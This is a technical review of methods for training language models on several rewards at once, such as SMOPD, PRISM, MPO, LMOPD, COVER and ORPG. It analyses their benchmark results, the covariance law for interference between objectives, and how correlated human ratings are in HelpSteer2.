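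SMOPD (Wang, Bao and colleagues, August 2026) deals with this in two stages. The first uses GDPO with skewed weights to train a teacher for each reward. In the tool-calling experiments, the format teacher is trained with 90% of the weight on format and 10% on accuracy, and the accuracy teacher with the reverse.

In the second stage, a student writes its own answers and learns from two signals at once:

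$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} + \lambda \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,t}\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_t$ is the plain average of the teachers' probabilities for the next token, so a formatting tag stays likely even if only the format teacher predicts it. The GDPO term weights the rewards equally and scores the whole answer. It can keep improving the student after the student matches the teachers and the distillation term no longer provides a training signal.

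The first experiments used 4,000 tool-calling examples. The table shows the accuracy reward and the share of correctly formatted answers on held-out examples from the same data, followed by accuracy on two other tool-use benchmarks.

| Model and training | Accuracy reward | Correct format | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 1.737 | 5.0% | 68.6% | 79.4% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 1.761 | 8.8% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
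| 1.5B, accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 70.5% | 80.9% |
| 1.5B, format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| 1.5B, SMOPD | 1.765 | 97.5% | 70.7% | 87.1% |
| 3B, GRPO | 1.783 | 97.5% | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| 3B, GDPO | 1.753 | 97.5% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| 3B, accuracy teacher | 1.795 | 95.0% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| 3B, format teacher | 1.740 | 97.2% | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| 3B, SMOPD | 1.763 | 97.5% | 77.2% | 77.4% |

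On the smaller model, correct format rises from 8.8% with GDPO to 97.5% with SMOPD (from 7 to 78 of the 80 test prompts). But the format teacher does equally well on its own, with a slightly higher accuracy reward than GDPO, so changing the reward weights in a single training run was enough to fix the formatting. Ordinary GRPO had no formatting problem on the larger model, where it also reached 97.5% and had a higher accuracy reward than SMOPD.

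The failure on the smaller model isn't inevitable either, since Liu and colleagues' GDPO runs averaged 80.7% correct format on a similar task with a model of the same size. However, Hamidieh and colleagues saw the same failure with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which did not learn the format within 100 steps when trained jointly on correctness and format, but did when trained only on format. Whether a jointly trained model learns a rare skill seems to depend on details of the setup.

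Merging the teachers helped most on API-Bank, where the smaller SMOPD model beat the format teacher by 6.9 points and GDPO by 3.5. With 597 test items, the lead over the format teacher is more than three standard errors, and the lead over GDPO is less than two. These scores count an answer as correct if a language model judges it equivalent to the reference. Under exact matching, the lead over the format teacher shrinks to 2.0 points. With the larger model, the format teacher scored higher than SMOPD on both measures.

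The results on BFCL are also mixed. SMOPD was 1.9 points behind GDPO on the smaller model and 1.9 points ahead on the larger one, where it tied with the accuracy teacher. The smaller student also picked up its format teacher's tendency to call a tool when none is suitable. On a BFCL test of avoiding such calls, GDPO scored 35%, the format teacher 16% and SMOPD 24%.

### Merging helpfulness and harmlessness

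The case for merging is stronger when neither teacher is good at everything. Wang, Bao and colleagues also trained chat models with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each teacher put 70% of the weight on its own reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 4.990 | 6.006 |
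| Helpfulness teacher | 5.153 | 5.848 |
| Harmlessness teacher | 4.865 | 6.179 |
| Distillation alone | 5.011 | 6.077 |
| Distillation with the GDPO term | 5.099 | 6.178 |

The final student nearly matched each teacher on that teacher's own reward, which no single run with fixed weights did. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Distillation alone gave a helpfulness score close to the average of the two teachers, and GDPO alone did even worse. Matching the average with the reverse KL divergence lowered the mean of the two scores from 5.65 to 5.56.

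On Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, each teacher scored below GDPO even on the reward it was trained for. SMOPD's overall score was 5.590, against 5.583 for GDPO and 5.605 for GD²PO, a variant that discards answers on which the rewards disagree. The student roughly matched GDPO despite its poor teachers, probably because of the GDPO term, but merging added little. On the two Qwen models, SMOPD beat GD²PO by 0.02 and 0.08.

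Two features of the comparison favour SMOPD. The reward models used in training also score the final answers, so the scores don't show whether people would prefer those answers. SMOPD also trains three policies of the same size, while GDPO trains one. A GDPO run with the same total computation would show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

### PRISM and the negative policy

PRISM, which Liang, Zhong and colleagues published in July 2026, is the method mentioned earlier that adds the logits of one positive policy per reward and subtracts those of a shared negative policy trained on failures. For whole answers, the combination it approximates is

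$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Liang and colleagues give the negative policy a weight of only 0.05. If the positive policies rate two tokens equally and the negative policy makes one of them ten times as likely as the other, that token's final probability is 11% lower than the other's. These small differences can still add up over an answer.

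During training, the combined policy generates the answers, and each positive policy learns from its own reward. Training a positive policy updates both its learned prefix and the shared network, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix. The rewards are less separate than they appear in the formula because their updates to the shared weights can still conflict.

The main experiment trained models to answer science questions correctly and in a set format. The overall score averages the percentages of responses with the correct format, the correct answer, and both, across the benchmarks ScienceQA and the harder GPQA.

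| Model | Best joint training | PRISM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, as published | 63.3 | 71.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recalculated | 63.3 | 65.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 | 0.6 |

The published figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B appears to contain an arithmetic error. PRISM's three GPQA percentages for this model are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which average 47.6, but the paper gives 58.45. The other GPQA averages in the table match their components. With the correct average, the gain falls from 8.0 points to about 2.6.

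Of the 17.8 points gained on the DeepSeek model, 11.6 come from better formatting, 5.0 from answers that are both correct and properly formatted, and 1.1 from accuracy alone. This model never used the required format before training, and joint training taught it only partly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PRISM answered only one more of the 448 GPQA questions correctly than GDPO did. As with SMOPD, the large improvement appears where joint training had failed to teach a format.

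PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool calling with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. PRISM scored 1.4 points higher on format and 1.3 points higher on the benchmark's own measure of accuracy, but 0.2 points lower on a stricter measure. Accuracy on the benchmark's measure fell from 53.5% to 52.6% when Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single one, and to 52.8% when they instead removed the negative policy. GDPO scored 52.1%. Each part may help a little, but these differences are small enough that a second training run could change them.

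PRISM also improved both helpfulness and harmlessness on three sets of prompts that involved no format. On one set, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the best joint training. Like SMOPD's scores, these come from the kind of reward model used in training.

In a tool-calling test, changing the weights of three policies at the time of use had the intended effects. Accuracy was highest when the correctness policy had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25 each. Giving the larger weight to the format policy produced the best format, and giving it to the length policy produced the longest reasoning. In one published example, the model bought cinema tickets as requested when correctness had the larger weight, but looked up showtimes instead when format or length did.

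Adding policies slowed responses only slightly. A response took 2.01 seconds with a single policy, 2.04 with two rewards and 2.12 with three, because the GPUs processed all the versions in parallel. With three rewards, each token still needs four passes through the network, and the memory for storing the text so far grows in the same way. Peak memory didn't change in the test, probably because the software had reserved it in advance. A busy server would have less spare capacity, so the extra load could be much more noticeable there.

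### Learning the weights between finished policies

PRISM leaves the choice of weights to the developer. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, calculate them for specialists that already exist. Their aim is to make the worst-served attribute as good as possible instead of maximising a fixed sum. The final policy is a product of the specialists, with weights that solve

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

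where the weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The sum over answers measures how much the specialists overlap. It equals one if they are identical and gets smaller as they disagree. MPO estimates it from 40 reference-model answers per prompt and adjusts the weights step by step, without reinforcement learning.

Minimising the overlap produces a compromise because, at the minimum, the product is equally far, in average KL divergence, from every specialist with a positive weight. A specialist gets zero weight only if the product is already at least as close to it as to the others. For example, when Wang, Gui and colleagues combined policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor under a weak KL penalty, the humor policy got almost no weight because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humor. Equal distances don't guarantee equal quality, however, because the distances depend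 on how much each specialist changed during training.

The main comparison used Qwen 2.5 7B. The joint-training baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, runs PPO on whichever of three rewards is lowest. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each model with the reference model, and the table shows win rates excluding ties.

| Penalty and method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$, joint training | 44.6% | 56.1% | 51.4% | 44.6% | 50.7% |
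| $\beta = 0.1$, averaged weights | 44.8% | 59.4% | 56.4% | 44.8% | 53.5% |
| $\beta = 0.1$, MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 46.3% | 51.2% |
| $\beta = 0.5$, joint training | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% | 46.1% | 51.6% |
| $\beta = 0.5$, averaged weights | 51.9% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| $\beta = 0.5$, MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 55.0% |

MPO had the highest minimum score across attributes at both penalties, as intended. With the weaker penalty, it led joint training on that score by only 1.7 points, which would be within the noise even with 1,000 comparisons per score, and all three methods made the model less helpful than the reference. With the stronger penalty, MPO's lead over joint training grew to 7 points, and it was the only method to beat the reference on every attribute.

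MPO's specialists learned from preference pairs through DPO, while joint training used PPO with three publicly available reward models. Because the training signals differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the rewards are combined. Wang, Gui and colleagues also say that MPO needs much less computation, but they give no timings. Choosing the weights does take less computation than another reinforcement learning run, but the developer still has to train every specialist and run all of them to produce each token.

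Removing one specialist at a time shows that the attributes competed. Without the helpfulness specialist, the helpfulness reward fell from 0.05 to −0.11, while harmlessness rose from 0.18 to 0.28 and humor from 0.19 to 0.29. Part of that rise came from the greater weight on the two remaining specialists. Less expectedly, removing the humor specialist lowered harmlessness as well as humor, with harmlessness falling from 0.18 to 0.04.

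### Putting the rewards in order

Some trade-offs are unacceptable at any weight. A short solution is useless if it is wrong, but any weighted product allows enough brevity to make up for some loss of accuracy. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) ranks the rewards instead of weighting them. Its method, LMOPD, chooses a teacher based on what is wrong with the student's answer, whereas Ma and colleagues choose one based on the domain of the prompt.

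The student learns from the specialist in correct reasoning if the answer is incorrect, or if it is correct but its reasoning scores below the average for that prompt. If the answer passes both checks but is longer than average, the student learns from the brevity specialist. An answer that passes all three checks leaves the student unchanged.

A brevity specialist could still teach the student to skip a necessary step. LMOPD therefore removes any part of its correction that opposes a higher-priority specialist. Suppose the student gives equal probability to three next tokens, one that ends the solution, one that starts a check and one that does neither. In log-probability, the brevity specialist's correction is $d = (2, -1, -1)$ and the reasoning specialist's is $c = (-1, 1, 0)$. Their inner product is −3, so they conflict, and LMOPD uses

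$$d' = d - \frac{d \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\,c = (2,-1,-1) + 1.5\,(-1,1,0) = (0.5,\; 0.5,\; -1)$$

This step lowers the target probability of ending the solution from 91% to 45% and gives checking the same 45%. It protects the reasoning specialist's preferences one token at a time, which doesn't guarantee a correct final answer.

Jang, Campos and Qi tested LMOPD on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. With two specialists, the student kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and 47% of the gain in conciseness. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, while the next best method kept about 57%. The other methods included averaging model weights, GDPO with up to 25 times as much weight on correctness, and joint training that rewarded reasoning and brevity only in correct answers.

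Choosing the teacher by priority worked better than choosing one at random, and removing the conflicting corrections further improved accuracy and correct reasoning. The advantage over joint training is harder to interpret because joint training used one reward for overall reasoning quality, whereas the four-specialist version of LMOPD had separate signals for correctness, verification and efficiency. That version also relied on several specialists that had each trained for 300 steps, as long as the whole joint run.

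## Where interference appears in joint training

A model trained jointly sometimes never learns a rare skill, as happened with the format rewards in the SMOPD and PRISM experiments. It can also learn a skill and then lose it. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics experiments with accuracy, clarity and conciseness rewards, accuracy repeatedly rose early in training, then fell while clarity improved and the answers got shorter.

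### When a small update helps or hurts an objective

Let $s$ be the combined score of an answer, usually a weighted sum of its rewards. An idealised training update multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, so the new probability is

$$p'(y \mid x) \approx p(y \mid x)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \bar s(x))\big]$$

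where $\bar s(x)$ is the average score of the model's current answers to the prompt. Answers that score above average become more likely. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ for one objective and summing over answers gives the covariance law:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

An objective therefore improves if the answers with high combined scores also tend to do well on that objective, and gets worse if they tend to do badly. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

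$$\text{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \text{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first part is never negative, so giving an objective more weight always helps it directly. The objective falls only if the other rewards lower it by more than the first part raises it.

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a problem. Answer A is correct but long and disorganised, so it earns one point for accuracy. Answer B is wrong but orderly and short, so it earns two points, one for clarity and one for brevity. The model starts with an 80% chance of giving A, and each update uses $\eta = 0.5$.

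| Updates | Average accuracy | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.97 |

The total rises at every step while accuracy collapses. At the start, the covariance between accuracy and the total is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (1-0) \times (1-2) = -0.16$. The law predicts that the first update will lower accuracy by 0.08, close to the actual 0.09.

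Lu and Jiang show that the law also applies to the clipped objectives in PPO and GRPO if clipping removes only a small part of the update.

### Training accuracy alone and with other objectives

To separate interference from ordinary instability, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each of the three rewards alone and on all three with equal weights. The scores are averages over three runs, and the early accuracy covers updates 20 to 40.

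| Trained on | Early accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Final clarity | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.416 | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.465 | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Early in training, the jointly trained model was 4 points less accurate than the model trained on accuracy alone. By the end, the gap was nearly 18 points, several times the variation between runs.

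The conciseness objective probably caused most of the interference. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, so those two objectives seem largely compatible. Training on conciseness alone reduced the answers to two tokens. The running average that sets the limit for conciseness also falls as answers get shorter, so an answer that was short enough early on may be too long later. Runs with two objectives at a time would test this explanation directly, but Lu and Jiang don't report any.

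### Other methods, tasks and models

Lu and Jiang also compared nine established methods of combining the objectives. Five work on the rewards, for example by adjusting the reward weights during training or by treating clarity and brevity as constraints. The other four work on the gradients, the directions in which the model's parameters have to move to improve each objective. Lu and Jiang tested these nine methods and their own on three small models, all on MATH-500.

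Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective harmed. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with equal weighting. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, 20 of them on the Qwen2.5 models. Interference therefore depended more on the model than on the method.

Three larger models had the same problem. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral 8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B, while their answers shrank to about 100 tokens. But Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems, and its answers were still about 650 tokens long at the end.

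The full study covers nine models and six data sets. These are the results with equal weights on the other five data sets:

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85 and clarity from 0.06 to 1.00 |
| Programming (MBPP) | The pass rate fell from 0.57 to 0.42 as programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Constraint following rose by 0.19 and helpfulness fell by 0.04 |
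| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 and harmlessness stayed at 0.999 |
| Summaries (XSum) | Coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79 |

The safety result is a weak test because harmlessness had almost no room to change. The classifier that scores harmlessness detects toxic language, so a polite answer to a dangerous request could still score well.

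On XSum, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The faithfulness reward measures how much of the summary matches a reference summary, while coverage measures how much of the reference appears in the summary. If the reference has 20 words, a four-word summary with three matching words scores 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.15 for coverage. Shortening the summaries was therefore an easy way to raise faithfulness, and the conciseness reward also favored it. This failure is partly due to the crude rewards, and better measures of faithfulness might avoid it.

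### What the covariance law misses

The law fits the IFEval result well. Helpfulness declined, and its covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of training prompts, a far larger share than for the other two objectives. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on almost no prompts, and XSum coverage collapsed with negative covariance on only 1.9% of prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness nearly doubled even though its average covariance was slightly below zero.

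Lu and Jiang explain these failures by noting that the law describes only a single update. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy could not fall over hundreds of updates if almost every update raised it a little. Something the law leaves out must have lowered it.

One possible source of interference is that prompts share weights. The law assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to each prompt independently. In a real network, learning to be brief on one problem also shortens the answers to others, including problems that need more working.

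Another is the difference between training and test problems. The covariance comes from the training set, which has only about 300 problems, and the model sees each of them many times. The accuracy scores come from about 100 other problems.

The covariance could also be misleading about length. Among several answers to the same problem, the shorter ones may be correct more often because a model tends to keep writing when its reasoning goes wrong. The model might still become less accurate if all its answers became much shorter.

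### COVER

Lu and Jiang use the covariance law to adjust the weights during training. Their method, COVER, measures the covariance between each reward and the push that the update actually gives each answer. It keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of this covariance and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is too low, the objective's weight rises:

$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

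With COVER's learning rate of $\eta_\lambda = 0.05$, a shortfall of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.5% per update. COVER never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total can fall when another weight rises. If every covariance meets its target, training continues with the current weights.

The main results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base depend heavily on the target for accuracy:

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
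|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The default target did no better than equal weights. The improvement to 0.435 requires a target of 0.40, but the covariance normally stays between 0.05 and 0.16. COVER never reaches that target and raises the weight on accuracy at every update, so it behaves more like a schedule than a controller that responds to interference. A fixed weight of 74% on accuracy would be a useful comparison, but the paper reports no such run on this task.

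On IFEval, COVER scored 0.714 for constraint following, compared with 0.676 when the researchers fixed the weights at COVER's own average values. But its helpfulness score was lower, at 0.729 compared with 0.764. Changing the weights over time may help, though the result could also reflect a different balance between the same two objectives.

On MATH-500, the more accurate methods generally wrote longer answers. COVER's answers at the highest target were over 60% longer than with equal weights. In a separate comparison with one run per method, two existing methods finished slightly more accurate than COVER (0.44 against 0.42), but their answers were three to four times as long. The model trained on accuracy alone was the most accurate, at 0.535 with 505 tokens. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects accuracy but makes answers longer.

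COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On the programming task, it cut the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with a lower conciseness score. On XSum, it raised the weight on coverage too late. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten updates, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. By the end its share was 68%, but coverage was no better than with equal weights.

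The best target also changes with the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 gave a final accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.299 for equal weights, but higher targets sometimes led to collapse. The three equal-weight runs at this size had a standard deviation of 0.21, so their average is only rough.

### Why the same training harms some models and not others

The covariance law can't explain why Qwen3 models improved on all three objectives while Qwen2.5 models lost accuracy. Lu and Jiang look for an answer in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out getting stuck far from the best policy. If $V$ is the average combined score and $V^*$ its highest possible value, the condition requires

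$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V), \qquad \mu > 0$$

so the gradient can be small only when the policy is nearly optimal. They derive this formula for $\mu$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\Big(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\, s^*\gamma - 2B\sigma_{\max}\Big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability of the best answer, $s^*$ is its score, and $B$ is an upper limit on scores. $\sigma_{\max}$ measures how strongly changes in the weights can move the logits, and $\gamma$ is larger when the training signals from different tokens reinforce each other. On their account, training can stall if the model rarely produces the best answer or if the signals from different tokens cancel out. The model then learns to give answers that satisfy the easy objectives instead.

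However, $\mu$ can never be positive under the theorem's own assumptions. One assumption is that no token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. For an answer of $L$ tokens, $\gamma$ is then at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\max}$, so a positive $\mu$ requires

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{L} > 2$$

But the same assumption means that $p^*$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^L$, so $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(\varepsilon L)$. The left-hand side therefore can't exceed $1/\sqrt{L}$, which is at most one. With a negative $\mu$, the inequality is true of any model, so the theorem doesn't explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Lu and Jiang also say that some of the quantities take too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so they did not test the account by measuring them.

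The intuition about rare answers may still be right. In the earlier example, a third answer, C, that is correct, orderly and short would earn three points. If the model initially gives C only once in a thousand attempts, exact updates lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.22 over seven updates as B takes over, then raise it to 0.99 by the twentieth as C overtakes B. A real training run samples only a few answers per prompt, so it may never sample C, in which case the model keeps giving B. A model that already gives short, correct answers fairly often would avoid this problem.

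Answer lengths fit this idea. Accuracy fell in models whose answers shrank to about 100 tokens, and the only Qwen3 run with interference was the one whose answers shrank to about 210 tokens. It is still unclear why the other Qwen3 runs kept longer answers.

### Correcting conflicting gradients

Another approach changes the update when the objectives' gradients conflict, meaning their inner product is negative. A small step along one gradient then worsens the other objective. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) attributes much of the harm from simply adding gradients to such conflicts.

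Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two objectives are $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is −3. PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and adds the results. MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which here puts 29% of the weight on the first. The last two columns show how fast each objective changes along the combined direction.

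| Rule | Combined direction | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Both corrections improve the second objective, which the plain sum would harm. But this improvement is guaranteed only for very small steps. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies the same projection as PCGrad, notes that the projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement with real optimiser steps and noisy gradients.

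Correcting conflicts between gradients can't help much when few gradients conflict. Lu and Jiang found that the cosine similarities between gradients on three models were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training. Accuracy still fell. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method they tested.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports better results from applying a related correction to several preference losses. In both summarisation and safety, it finds better trade-offs than earlier methods that don't use reward models.

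### MGDA-Decoupled

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) adapts MGDA to DPO, giving each objective its own preference pairs and loss. Ordinary MGDA tends to favour objectives with small gradients. If one gradient is a hundred times as long as another and perpendicular to it, the shorter one gets 99.99% of the weight, even if its objective is already nearly solved. MGDA-Decoupled divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights. This gives more weight to an objective with a high loss and a small gradient, which is probably far from solved.

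The method then applies those weights to the original gradients, which weakens MGDA's guarantee. If the scaled gradients are the two in the example above and the losses are 10 and 1, the actual update is about $(8.1, 0.7)$, which makes the second objective worse. This is probably a minor problem in the paper's experiments, because every DPO loss starts at the same value.

The experiments used two small models trained on UltraFeedback, a data set of answers rated for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the best-rated answers in the data set. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

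| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on the total of the four ratings | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights on the four losses | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives with both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues interpret this as movement towards the Pareto front instead of along it, but the overall leads are only 1.2 and 0.7 points. With about 15,000 test prompts, each lead is roughly one standard error if the two sets of judgements are independent. The significance tests compare each method only with the original model, and the four objectives overlap heavily, so winning on all of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

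The researchers acknowledge that these objectives rarely conflict. Honesty and truthfulness are similar, and all four sets of preference pairs use the same pool of answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the method would handle objectives like accuracy and brevity.

### ORPG

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, report much larger gains with reinforcement learning. Their method gives each reward its own clipped objective and combines the two gradients, using a projection like PCGrad's if they conflict. If one objective has priority, the method corrects only the other objective's gradient.

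When the gradients don't conflict, ORPG makes their influence slightly more equal. It turns the plain sum part of the way towards one in which each gradient's length is replaced by its square root, without changing the plain sum's length. If the gradients have lengths of 9 and 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, their relative influence changes from 9:1 to about 7.4:1.

The first experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to be useful and harmless. GD²PO, GDPO and ORPG used the same two reward models. The last four rows of the table add the parts of ORPG one at a time.

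| Method | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Separate objectives, plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| With conflict correction only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| With rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

Most of the improvement in usefulness comes from rebalancing gradients that don't conflict. No conflicts occurred in the runs with a plain sum or with conflict correction only, so those two methods were identical in practice and the difference of about 0.02 between them is due to chance. Adding conflict correction to rebalancing gained only 0.03 and 0.05.

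ORPG improved both scores rather than trading one for the other. But the reward models used in training also scored the test answers. The three ORPG training runs had unusually similar usefulness scores, with a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum. They may have converged on a style of answer that these reward models score highly, so the gain needs checking with human judges or different reward models.

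The second experiment rewarded correct mathematics answers of at most 4,000 tokens, giving priority to correctness. Fang and colleagues measured accuracy with answers limited to 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy, 2,048 | Accuracy, 4,096 | Accuracy, 8,192 | Average length, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 1,568 |
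| GDPO | 51.9% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| ORPG | 47.0% | 59.0% | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG was more accurate than the original model at every limit and used fewer tokens. It differed from GRPO and GDPO mostly in how it balanced accuracy against length. Its answers were longer, and they were more accurate under the loosest limit but less accurate under the tightest.

The gradient corrections did little here. A plain sum of the separate gradients reached 66.0% accuracy with 2,400 tokens and scored 0.524 on a combined measure of accuracy and brevity, against 0.523 for full ORPG. Both versions compare lengths only among correct answers, much like the gated reward in the GDPO experiments, and this may explain more of their lead over GRPO than the gradient corrections do.

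Neither Fang and colleagues nor Vári-Kakas and colleagues report training on each objective alone, so their results can't show how much joint training reduced performance on each objective, or how much of that loss the corrections recovered.

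## How separable the attributes stay

A model can improve on every objective even if the developer cannot change one without changing the others. Sometimes this happens because annotators give two attributes nearly the same scores, so a model trained on those scores has little chance to learn to tell the attributes apart.

### Whether the ratings are separate

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of 21,362 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the table, agreement measures how closely different annotators' ratings of the same attribute match, with 1 for perfect agreement. The last column, calculated from the correlations and standard deviations, shows how many points each rating tends to rise when helpfulness rises by one.

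| Attribute | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness | Rise per point of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Helpfulness and correctness are almost a single attribute in these data. Under the covariance formula for ideal training, more weight on helpfulness would raise correctness nearly as much as helpfulness itself and would hardly change verbosity. This estimate is rough because the formula uses the covariance across different answers to the same prompt, while these correlations pool answers to all prompts.

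The correlations also depend on which models wrote the answers. In the original HelpSteer data, which came from a weaker model, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Nearly all the answers in the newer data are coherent, so coherence is less predictive of helpfulness there. A developer therefore can't assume that attributes that look separate in a public data set will be separate in another model's answers.

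Some of the overlap between helpfulness and correctness is real, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Some may come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every individual rating. The agreement figures are some evidence of this. If two annotators' ratings agree at 0.79, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing, their averages could hardly correlate above 0.92 if the rating errors on the two were unrelated. The actual correlation is 0.94, so annotators who overrate an answer's correctness probably tend to overrate its helpfulness too, though the margin is small and the reliability is an estimate.

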